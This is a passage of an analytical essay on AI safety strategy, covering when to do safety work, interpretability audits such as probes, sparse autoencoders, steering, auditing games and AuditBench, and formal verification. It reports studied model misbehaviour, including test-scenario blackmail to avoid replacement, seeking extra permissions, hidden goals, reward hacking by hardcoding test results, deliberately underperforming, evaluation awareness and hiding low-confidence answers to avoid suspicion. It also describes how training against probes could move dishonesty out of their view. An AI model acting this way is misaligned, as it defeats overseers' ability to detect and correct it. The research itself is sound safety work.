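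Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and do more of the specific research in later decades. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was real, or to give the subject academic standing. People who replied in 2014 thought he had understated the value of direct work. One argued that a movement has to be about something, that researchers are drawn to interesting research while talk about it attracts people who like to talk, and that people learn things by trying that they can't learn by planning.

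The recommendation relied on Ord's forecast that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away, which he based on a survey in which the median expert expected an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. His argument for delay weakens as that date gets closer, because researchers can now study the systems they are worried about, whereas in 2014 they had to guess what a frontier model would look like. Nearsightedness still applies to methods that would take another ten years, since developers may be building something quite different by then.

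### Working for early AI or late AI

Another reply to Ord in 2014 pointed out that today's safety research will be a larger share of the total if AI arrives in 10 years than if it arrives in 50, assuming most of the research will happen after the first 20. Cotton-Barratt (2015) developed this idea into two models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He compared work on problem S, where roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with work on problem L, where it arrives in 20 to 70 years.

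Both models assume that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of effort. This makes sense when nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose a solution is equally likely to need 10 to 100 researcher-years, 100 to 1,000, or 1,000 to 10,000. Going from 10 researcher-years to 100 then raises the chance of success by a third, and going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by another third, although it takes ten times as much extra work. The value of one more researcher-year is therefore proportional to 1 ÷ r, where r is the total work people will do before the deadline.

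In what might be called the fixed-effort model, extra work today has no effect on how much other people do. The value of work on S relative to work on L is

v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work is to it, and r is the total work the problem will get. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, gave a median probability ratio of 0.22, meaning they thought late AI was between four and five times as likely as early AI. They thought today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to early AI, because people can see that problem more clearly, and they expected the late problem to get 10 times as much work in total. By these estimates, an extra unit of work was worth about 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3 times as much when aimed at early AI as when aimed at late AI.

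In the growth model, today's work attracts more work, which attracts more in turn. If somebody raises all the work ever done on a problem by 1%, the total stays 1% higher from then on. Because returns are logarithmic, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. What matters is how easy it is to add 1%, and that is easiest where people have done least so far. Writing h for the work done to date,

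v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [h(L) ÷ h(S)]

The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on the late problem as on the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. After this adjustment, work aimed at late AI comes out about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI.

Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He mainly concluded that neither kind of work is hundreds of times better than the other, so a very good opportunity in one usually beats an ordinary opportunity in the other. He also saw weak support for doing more work on early AI.

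The support is weak. Five people gave estimates for most of the inputs, and their answers for r(L) ÷ r(S) ran from 1.4 to 30. In the fixed-effort model, using the lowest estimate for every input gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt himself noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

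The inputs are also out of date. "Within 20 years" of 2015 meant by 2035, and few specialists would now call that only a quarter or a fifth as likely as the following half-century. Raising the probability ratio to 1 alone would make early work 15 times as valuable in the fixed-effort model and 3 times as valuable in the growth model. But the other inputs have changed too. Far more people now work on the safety of current models, which lowers the value of adding one more. The formulas are still useful for finding which input two people disagree about.

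### Spending now or saving

A funder also chooses how much to spend now and how much to save. Spending builds up research and influence over AI developers, while saving earns interest. Economists would treat the funder as choosing the spending schedule that maximizes the chance of success, averaged over all the dates on which dangerous AI might arrive.

Success also may not follow the logarithmic curve. Perhaps the first few million dollars achieve almost nothing, the next hundred million make most of the difference, and anything beyond that adds little. A graph of success against preparation would then be S-shaped, and the best schedule would depend on which part of the curve the funder can reach.

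A hypothetical foundation has $100 million, which would double if invested for ten years. Dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive next year or in eleven years. If the foundation spends everything now, it will have funded $100 million of work by the time AI arrives in either case. If it invests the money for ten years first, it will have funded nothing if AI arrives next year and $200 million of work if AI arrives in eleven years.

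Suppose the problem is hard, so that $100 million brings a 10% chance of success and $200 million brings 60%. Spending now gives a 10% chance, while saving gives half of 60%, or 30%, because AI is equally likely to come early or late. The foundation should therefore bet on AI coming late. If the problem is easier, so that $100 million brings a 60% chance and $200 million brings 90%, spending now gives 60% and saving gives 45%. If the problem is so hard that $100 million brings 1% and $200 million brings 2%, both plans give 1%, so the timing makes no difference.

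Other factors also affect when to spend. Influence over AI companies may get more expensive as governments and investors compete for it, which is a reason to spend on it early. But some research should perhaps be funded later, because it can lose its relevance when developers change how they build models. A foundation that expects clear warning before dangerous AI arrives might want to keep some money for that moment, but only if people could still do something useful with it in the time left. That depends partly on earlier work, since an emergency budget is of little use without trained researchers and an agreed plan.

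### Do only the measures ready in time count?

Some people in AI safety argue, correctly, that a technique counts only if developers deploy it in time. A perfect audit cannot prevent a catastrophe that happened a year earlier. This is a good reason to be suspicious of any proposal without a date, but it does not mean that researchers should work only on what will be ready by the most likely arrival date of dangerous AI.

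Suppose a modest monitoring tool will be ready in a year, has a 95% chance of being in time, and would remove 5% of the risk. An ambitious verification method needs ten years and has a 30% chance of being in time. If it is in time, it has a 50% chance of working, and if it works it would remove 40% of the risk. On average, the monitoring tool removes 4.75% of the risk and the verification method removes 6%. The verification method is the better bet, even though it will probably remove no risk, as long as its chance of being in time stays above about 24%.

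People who favour the early measures have better arguments than the slogan. Planning for the next two years is unpleasant because so few options are left, so researchers may plan for the 2030s instead because it is more comfortable. Work for early AI also tends to remain useful if AI comes late. A team that builds monitoring for today's models learns things it can use on later ones, whereas a half-finished verification method may be useless if AI comes early. In the example, starting with the monitoring tool would be best if the same team could spend the following nine years on verification and finish only a little later.

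In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that planners should spread their probabilities over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between early and late ones. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with 80% of his probability between 3 and 100 years away. By transformative AI he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AI soon, has a wide distribution for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. He considers 2028 the single most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

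Ord warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear up, because it probably won't until the events have begun, and by then only crude responses will be left. He also objects to officials who hear that experts disagree and then pick the date they like best. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Ord then works out how much value a project loses by being slow. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if timing didn't matter. By this reckoning, a five-year safety project has to be only 1.25 times as good as one that is certain to be in time. Kokotajlo's distribution puts 63% of the probability before the end of the next American presidential term, in January 2033,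 so a project that takes effect only then would have to be 2.7 times as good. A slightly better classifier is unlikely to meet that threshold, but an audit that could catch most hidden goals instead of one in seven would.

The risk of being late is only one drawback of work that takes years to pay off. Ord notes that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable, sometimes by more than the risk of being late does. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for these drawbacks. He thinks governments and the wider world do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while specialists in AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late.

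Long projects also have to suit the conditions that exist when they are finished. Ord points out that nine years before his essay there were no large language models, and that by 2035 different companies may lead the field and different people will be in government. An audit that relies on the details of today's models could be ready on time but not work on the models then in use. This is nearsightedness again, and it is a reason to favour long-term research into general questions, such as how to check any audit, over perfecting one tool for one design.

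Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, considers how much good people could do if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, separately from how likely each date is. People trying to prevent an AI takeover could probably reduce the risk most in the 2027 case, because the risk is greater and fewer others would have had time to respond. But the note estimates that a future without a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, mainly because a sudden change in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize extreme power. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. These estimates rest on judgement, and the difference would be smaller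 for a reader who is less worried about concentrated power.

The note gives different advice about people and money. Researchers who already know the field can start at once, and Forethought finds it plausible that they should focus on the earliest dates when AI might arrive. Large sums are harder to use quickly because new organisations need time to hire and train, so the money probably does more good if AI arrives somewhat later. A company could likewise assign its most experienced safety engineers to measures for the next model, and use money it can't spend well this year to train the people who will build the audit.

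## Interpretability audits: high promise, partial readiness

Interpretability audits are slow to develop but may be worth waiting for. Behavioural tests can't distinguish a model with no harmful goals from one that hides them whenever it recognises a test. Any evidence of the difference must be in the computations behind the answers, which a mature audit would examine.

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) compares asking a model about deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers can be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Amodei wants developers to be able to scan a new model, much as an MRI scans a patient, for tendencies such as lying or seeking power. They would correct any problems with more training, then scan again to check whether the training had worked. Such scans could also settle some arguments about the risk of deception. When the essay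 was published, nobody had detected deceitful reasoning in a model in a realistic setting, so the case for worrying rested on theory, which some people found compelling and others laughable.

Amodei described a race between interpretability research and advances in the models. Amodei thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it was basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. But Amodei bet that reliable scans of very advanced models would take 5 to 10 years, until 2030 to 2035. Anthropic set a nearer goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

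To narrow the gap, Amodei called for more researchers to work on interpretability and for rules requiring companies to disclose how they use it. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, which might give the United States a lead of a year or two, part of which could be used for this work. He did not call for mandatory audits in the essay, because it was not yet clear what the law should require.

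### How the main tools work

Most neurons in a language model respond to many unrelated things, because the model stores concepts as combinations of neurons. This lets it store more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. A hundred neurons can stand for only 100 concepts if each has its own, but they form 4,950 different pairs. Early researchers had hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, and they did find a few like this in models that recognise images, such as a neuron that detects cars.

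A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack the combinations. Researchers first record a model's activations while it processes a large amount of text. They then train a second, smaller network to rewrite each list of activations, x, as a much longer list, f, and to rebuild the original from f alone. In the standard version, training minimises

(error in rebuilding x) + λ × (sum of the sizes of the entries in f)

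The second term penalizes using many entries, so nearly all end up at zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the method works, each remaining entry, or feature, stands for one concept. People or other AI models then read the passages that activate a feature and give it a label.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case those 30 million would be 3% or less of the total. The features' labels can also be misleading. *The Story So Far*, a guide to the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might respond to anything vaguely religious or awe-inspiring, or to text with no clear connection. Different teams have also mapped the same model differently.

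A linear probe is much simpler because it detects one concept that researchers have chosen in advance. Suppose a model has only three activations, which average (0.8, 0.1, 0.4) on questions about weapons and (0.2, 0.1, 0.0) on other questions. Subtracting the second list from the first gives a "weapons direction" of (0.6, 0.0, 0.4). To score a new question, the probe multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the direction and adds the results. A question with activations (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) scores 0.54, and one with (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) scores 0.10. With a threshold of 0.3, the probe flags only the first.

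A probe takes very little compute to run, but it finds only what somebody thought to look for, and its accuracy depends on the examples used to train it. It also detects a topic more easily than a goal. A model summarising a spy novel has to represent deception, so a probe may flag it even though the model isn't deceiving anyone.

In steering, researchers add or subtract a multiple of some direction in a model's activations while it runs, then see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In another experiment, Claude had the chance to blackmail an employee who was about to replace it. Adding a direction associated with desperation made blackmail more likely, and adding one associated with calm made it less likely. Steering gives stronger evidence than a probe's reading because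 it tests whether a direction affects behaviour.

Steering can also expose a bad guess about what a feature does. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic studied cases in which the model tried to give itself extra permissions on a computer. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active at the time. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, not less, apparently because they had supported thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

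### Searching for hidden goals

Researchers test these tools in auditing games, in which one team gives a model a secret goal and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the secret goal. According to Amodei, some teams used interpretability tools productively.

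Three successes out of four is encouraging, but that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The teams also knew something was wrong with the model, and an auditor of a new model wouldn't know that.

In later experiments with a similar game, the target was a version of Claude whose single hidden motivation made it put chocolate in every recipe, ask for tips and break coding conventions. Some interpretability tools let an auditor win, but Anthropic says they did so by helping to trace the odd behaviour to the training data that caused it. A goal that develops by accident may have little or no such data behind it. Anthropic therefore withheld the training data when it tested its tool for translating activations into English. This made the test harder and more realistic, which partly explains the tool's success rate of 12% to 15%.

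People can play an auditing game only once, since afterwards they know the answer. AuditBench avoids this problem by using an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models 14 kinds of quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, or praise reserved for researchers at Anthropic. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

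| What the investigator could use | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and varied text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, and varied first words forced into the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and reports from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

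Only the last of these tools works on the inside of the model, and it hurt the investigation most. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, though they helped in particular cases. In one group of models secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the quirk in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. Two of the behavioural tools raised this to 15 of 16.

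The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. They planted some quirks with documents that described the behaviour and others with example conversations, then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. On models trained on documents with the weaker method, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those trained on documents with the stronger method, internal tools lowered it by between three and four percentage points. On the hardest models, which combined example conversations with the stronger method, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

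AuditBench is therefore evidence against internal tools, but only weak evidence for behavioural ones. Asking a model to continue a text works best on models that learned their quirk from texts, so part of the 58% comes from how the researchers planted the quirks. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite another 2025 game in which Taylor and colleagues found that outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

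Some of the failures were due to the investigator rather than the tools. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results directly into its code. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same evidence.

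AuditBench also doesn't measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a sound model, since every model in the benchmark has a planted quirk. This matters for release decisions because a company whose auditor always reported ten suspicions would need some other way to decide which, if any, were true.

Newer work is moving away from planted quirks. *Would this change your answer?* describes tests that score an interpretability tool by how much it improves an AI system's predictions of another model's behaviour. These tests could work on behaviour that nobody planted, because researchers can check a prediction without knowing what is going on inside the model.

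### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up its goal of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team writes that it was disappointed with the progress of such work, including its own. Most techniques struggled when large models reasoned at length and took many actions in complicated settings, which is the behaviour that now matters most. Models had also become more interesting to study directly, because some now cheated on tasks or recognised when they were being tested, giving researchers examples of the problems they cared about.

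The team had learned this partly from sparse autoencoders, which it spent much of 2024 studying. It had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much the improvement mattered. Practical tests were more informative. For example, the researchers had predicted that probes built from a few labelled features would handle unfamiliar data better than other probes, which proved mostly false. They concluded that sparse autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a set of examples and study that.

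The team now starts from a task on which it can measure success. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and designs new ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to spend only two weeks exploring before looking for a task that would test what they found.

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived this direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses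 the same case to argue for simple methods.

The steering removed only part of the model's test awareness and may have changed other things as well, so the 8% is not its true rate of misbehaviour. The Google DeepMind team regards it as a core difficulty to show that a change in behaviour comes from removing the awareness and not from a side effect. Still, even a crude tool was enough to reveal that the original 0% would have badly misled a developer who relied on it.

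Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also doubts that interpretability will ever detect deception in very advanced AI with high reliability. One reason is that an audit that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model isn't deceptive. Finding a circuit that produces lies would be informative, but to rule one out, researchers would need to understand nearly all of the model, and nobody knows whether 90% or 99.99% would be enough. A model may combine some simple mechanisms with many rare special cases that tools miss. It might also learn to compute in ways that a particular tool can't read.

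Behavioural tests and internal evidence both have serious gaps. Amodei is right that a deceitful model can fake its answers, but that doesn't make internal evidence trustworthy. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda settled for a more modest aim, saying that recognising 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would still help, as long as developers also used other techniques. Taken literally, that would miss about a fifth of what the model was representing at any moment. This standard is useful for one check among several, but far too low for a guarantee.

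### The case for full understanding

Some researchers think this gives up too early. Nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work by naming a practical application it would have within ten years, roughly the horizon the Google DeepMind team prefers. If safety eventually depends on a scientific theory of how these models work, a field that requires practical results from every project within months may never develop that theory.

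*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to how interpretability research is judged. Researchers do the extra work of studying a model's internals, but others judge them against behavioural methods that don't require this work. The research that survives is whatever beats those methods on the chosen task, and it may not have taught anyone much about the model. The critic cites Anthropic's translation tool as a method that neither beats behavioural methods nor teaches much about the model. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and the tool can invent thoughts the model never had.

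The Google DeepMind team's partial answer is that a task can itself test understanding. Examples include auditing games and predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving. The team doesn't want ambitious work to end. It describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but thinks an additional researcher will usually achieve more elsewhere.

But the critics are right that it is risky to drop every method that loses to simple prompting today. Behavioural methods win many comparisons because today's models leave clues in what they write, and a method that loses now might be the only one that works on a model that leaves none. The AuditBench results fit this worry to some extent, since the best behavioural tools lost most of their advantage on the models that concealed their quirks best. Internal tools did no better on those models, so this is a reason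 to keep funding the ambitious work, but not evidence that it will succeed.

### What interpretability does in release decisions

Companies already use interpretability before they release models, mostly to check whether they can trust their other tests. Anthropic reports this work in its system cards, the documents that describe a new model's testing. For Mythos Preview, researchers used a probe and found awareness of being tested between 8% and 17% of the time, depending on the experiment. When they suppressed this awareness, the model became modestly more willing to go along with harmful instructions and misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little.

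The reassuring half of that result is hard to interpret because, as *The Story So Far* points out, the suppression had some effect, but nobody knows whether it removed 1% of the awareness or all of it. Anthropic therefore also wrote tests that were harder to recognise, a behavioural solution to a problem measured with internal tools.

Tools that turn activations into text can go further than a probe because nobody has to choose the concept first. In one test, Mythos Preview came across an answer key while working on a question. It gave the correct answer with low confidence, and the tool's output suggested that it chose to do so because high confidence would "look suspicious". In a blackmail test on a Claude model, the tool produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing of the kind. On a popular set of coding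 problems, the tool found signs of test awareness in 26% of cases.

Anthropic acknowledges that the tool sometimes invents details, such as a phrase about a white jacket in a text that contained no jacket. Researchers can catch such mistakes by rereading the text, but they cannot check statements about the model's reasoning this way. They therefore look for themes that recur across many explanations and try to confirm them by other means before fully trusting them.

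Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts the analysis of model internals in a section on how reliable the alignment assessment is. The assessment also draws on other evidence, including trial use inside the company, a review of the training data and automated behavioural tests. Anthropic raised its rating of the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because of how models had behaved in incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. But the card also gives a reason to want better tools for examining internals. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected, which the company took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor.

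Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to go wrong, the nature of the training actually used, and the alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes mainly to the alignment assessment. The report calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone, so the stronger conclusion depends on the four not failing together. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This could weaken the assessment, and also the evidence from earlier models if Anthropic judged them by similar tests.

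By November, test awareness had become common. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2's automated tests, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the interpretability readings connected test awareness to something the model did. This was true of 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness affects the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of its transcripts, all of them among the 57% that show no evaluation awareness. If it would otherwise have misbehaved equally often in the remaining 43%, the real rate is about 1.8%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in every one of those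 transcripts, the real rate is 44%. Awareness might even increase misbehaviour, if the model takes more risks when it concludes that nothing is real. A company deciding on a release needs to know which of these is closest to the truth, and it can't determine that from a count of aware transcripts.

### The 2027 target

Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems "by 2027". That leaves less than a month if the deadline is the start of the year, or about thirteen months if it is the end. Its best published result on the hidden-motivation game would have to more than triple to pass 50%, and that game has only a single target with a planted goal.

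Anthropic's more recent plans are more modest. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in May 2026, does not repeat the 2027 target. Instead, it set a goal for 1 October of systematic assessments of each model's behaviour that include interpretability findings and use methods researchers have tried out on intentionally misaligned models. The goal is sensible, and the field needs such trials, but a company can meet it by carrying out the assessments, regardless of what share of problems they catch.

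On the published evidence, the target looks out of reach without a sudden improvement, though one could still happen. According to the same roadmap, AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and such systems could work on interpretability too. But they would also be the systems most in need of an audit, and a company would have to trust their research before it had a reliable way to check them. Amodei's longer forecast of 2030 to 2035 could still prove right.

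### Readiness belongs to a use

The same interpretability tool can be ready for one job and years away from another, so a single verdict on whether interpretability is ready would mislead a planner. Suppose a probe catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that 100 conversations in a million are dangerous. The probe flags about 50,000 conversations, of which 90 are dangerous. If the company banned users on this evidence, more than 99% of the bans would be wrong. But it could send the flagged conversations to a stronger classifier. A classifier that would add 20% to computing costs when run on every conversation would add only 1% when run on the flagged 5%. Anthropic's weapons classifier already uses a by-product of interpretability research in this way.

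Mistakes do little harm when engineers use interpretability to look for the cause of a known fault, because they can check its suggestions against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and an interpretability tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. If the tool had been wrong, they would have lost some time, but they could have found the error by checking the data. The tool is too expensive for large-scale monitoring, but that matters little to an engineer with a few strange conversations to explain.

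When an audit clears a model for release, no later check can catch what it missed. The audit has to find problems that nobody has described, in a model that may be hiding them, and a clean result has to be good evidence that the problems aren't there. The 2026 experiments give no reason to think any tool can do this yet. An audit can still be one imperfect check among several, as in the "bumpers" plan.

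Using a probe to train a model is even riskier, for the same reason that it is risky to train a model to satisfy a monitor of its written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty, but dishonesty still helps the model earn reward on its tasks, training may move the model's representation of dishonesty to another direction, which the probe doesn't detect. So a company can use its probes for monitoring today, but should keep at least some of them out of training.

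## Formal verification: strong guarantees for part of the problem

A model may learn to evade a probe, but a mathematical proof is much harder to evade because no system, however capable, can write a valid proof of a false statement. Formal verification can therefore give a stronger guarantee than any test or audit, but only for properties that someone has stated mathematically.

### How a proof of safety works

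A proof of safety needs a mathematical model of the world in which the system will operate and a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. The proof shows that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as modeled.

Suppose a computer controls the inlet valve of a water tank that overflows above 100 cm. Once a minute, the computer reads the level, closes the valve if the reading is above 95 cm, and opens it otherwise. The world model consists of three assumptions: an open valve raises the level by at most 3 cm a minute, a closed valve lets nothing in, and the sensor is never wrong by more than 1 cm. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 cm.

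Suppose the level is at most 99 cm at one reading. If the reading is above 95, the valve closes and the level stays at or below 99. If the reading is 95 or less, the true level is at most 96, and it can rise by at most 3 cm before the next reading, so it still can't exceed 99. The same argument applies to every later minute, so a tank that starts at or below 99 cm never overflows. The proof covers every possible pattern of inflow, which no number of trial runs could do.

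Suppose heavy rain raises the pressure in the pipe, and an open valve lets in 6 cm a minute. If the true level is 96 cm and the sensor reads 95, the controller leaves the valve open and the tank overflows within the minute. The proof is still valid, but the world model was wrong. A poor specification can do as much damage. If the tank supplies a hospital, it must not run dry either, yet a controller that never opened the valve would meet the specification.

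An engineer worried about rain could assume a rise of up to 6 cm and close the valve at 93 cm instead of 95. The tank would hold slightly less water, but the proof would still hold in the storm. Specialists call this a sound over-approximation. The model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as the range it allows includes what does happen.

Proofs about real software can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so people rely on a program to check them. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and the checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. People who trust the checker don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, so they can use proofs written by an AI system that might be hostile.

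### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using formal verification to protect people from powerful AI. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Before an AI system's outputs can affect the world, a verifier checks them against a model of the world and approves them only if it can show that they meet a safety specification. The guarantee may be an absolute proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

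The first argument for the proposal is that testing can find faults but cannot show that none are left. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to follow civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

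The proposal allows for different degrees of rigour. A world model might be a simulator that nobody can inspect, equations that experts have checked, or a description derived from the laws of physics. Verifiers are rated on a scale from 0 to 10, ranging from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees require level 8 or above. They also expect the cost to fall over time, since developers could reuse specifications and methods for each new model but have to repeat tests every time. Rival countries could check each other's proofs without trusting each other.

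Like Google DeepMind's researchers, Dalrymple and colleagues want an "anytime" portfolio in which developers use tests now while others work on stronger guarantees. Even if the most ambitious versions of this work fail, they expect some useful partial results, such as AI chips that provably work only in a permitted place.

Bridges are an easy case, though. Everybody agrees about what a bridge must not do, and engineers can measure the loads on it.

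### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that neural networks are far too large for verification tools to handle usefully, since even a small model has a few billion parameters. Researchers could simplify the problem by ignoring the rounding in the computer's arithmetic, but then their conclusions would not apply to the real model.

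One reply is that nobody has to verify the network. In the tank example, a neural network could control the valve most of the time, while a simple verified program closed it whenever the reading passed 95 cm. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, describes a general version in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, where an unverified controller runs the system only while a more cautious backup could still return it to safety.

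Another reply is to extract what the network has learned and verify that instead. *Provably Safe AI* describes a toy network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network's method into ordinary code, and the researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. However, addition is an extremely easy target because everyone knows what the right answer is. Nobody has a comparable description of what a frontier model does, so for now the objection holds for proofs about the model's general behaviour. The objection is much weaker against proofs about a program that checks or limits the model.

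Claims about the physical world are also hard to prove. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a prover would also need very accurate data about the starting conditions. NASA's guarantee for the Perseverance Mars lander, for example, covered the internal workings of its software but not the landing. Hatfield-Dodds adds that if a proof relies on a world model, someone must still show that the model matches reality.

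Ammann answers that a model need not be exact if it is a sound over-approximation. Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a backup when the data depart from the model. She points out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so others can inspect them.

Writing an assumption down doesn't make it safe to rely on, but it does allow people to calculate how much depends on it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If a world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee that is certain within the model holds in reality with a probability of at least

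(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. Suppose the assumptions about the tank have a one-in-a-million chance of failing each minute. The guarantee is then worth at least 99.86% for a day, but only 59% for a year. That may be acceptable for a water tank with somebody nearby to mop up, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Biology is harder still. Some supporters have suggested that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann thinks a cruder check might be enough for viruses. Software would examine whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and the machine would make the sequence only if the software ruled this out. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, require reliable predictions about a very large number of protein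 pairs, and miss a crop disease that caused a famine without infecting people.

The third difficulty is specifying harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who receives it, what they do with it and which borderline cases count as harm. Developers can specify something easier to measure instead, but a system that optimises hard for that measure may satisfy it while still doing harm.

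Ammann accepts that conversation is too open-ended for this approach, which she recommends for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. But she also presents the approach as a way to use AI that might be able to exploit human psychology. A critic in the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology and, if the answer is to use such AI only for tasks with provable solutions, how much economically valuable work would be left.

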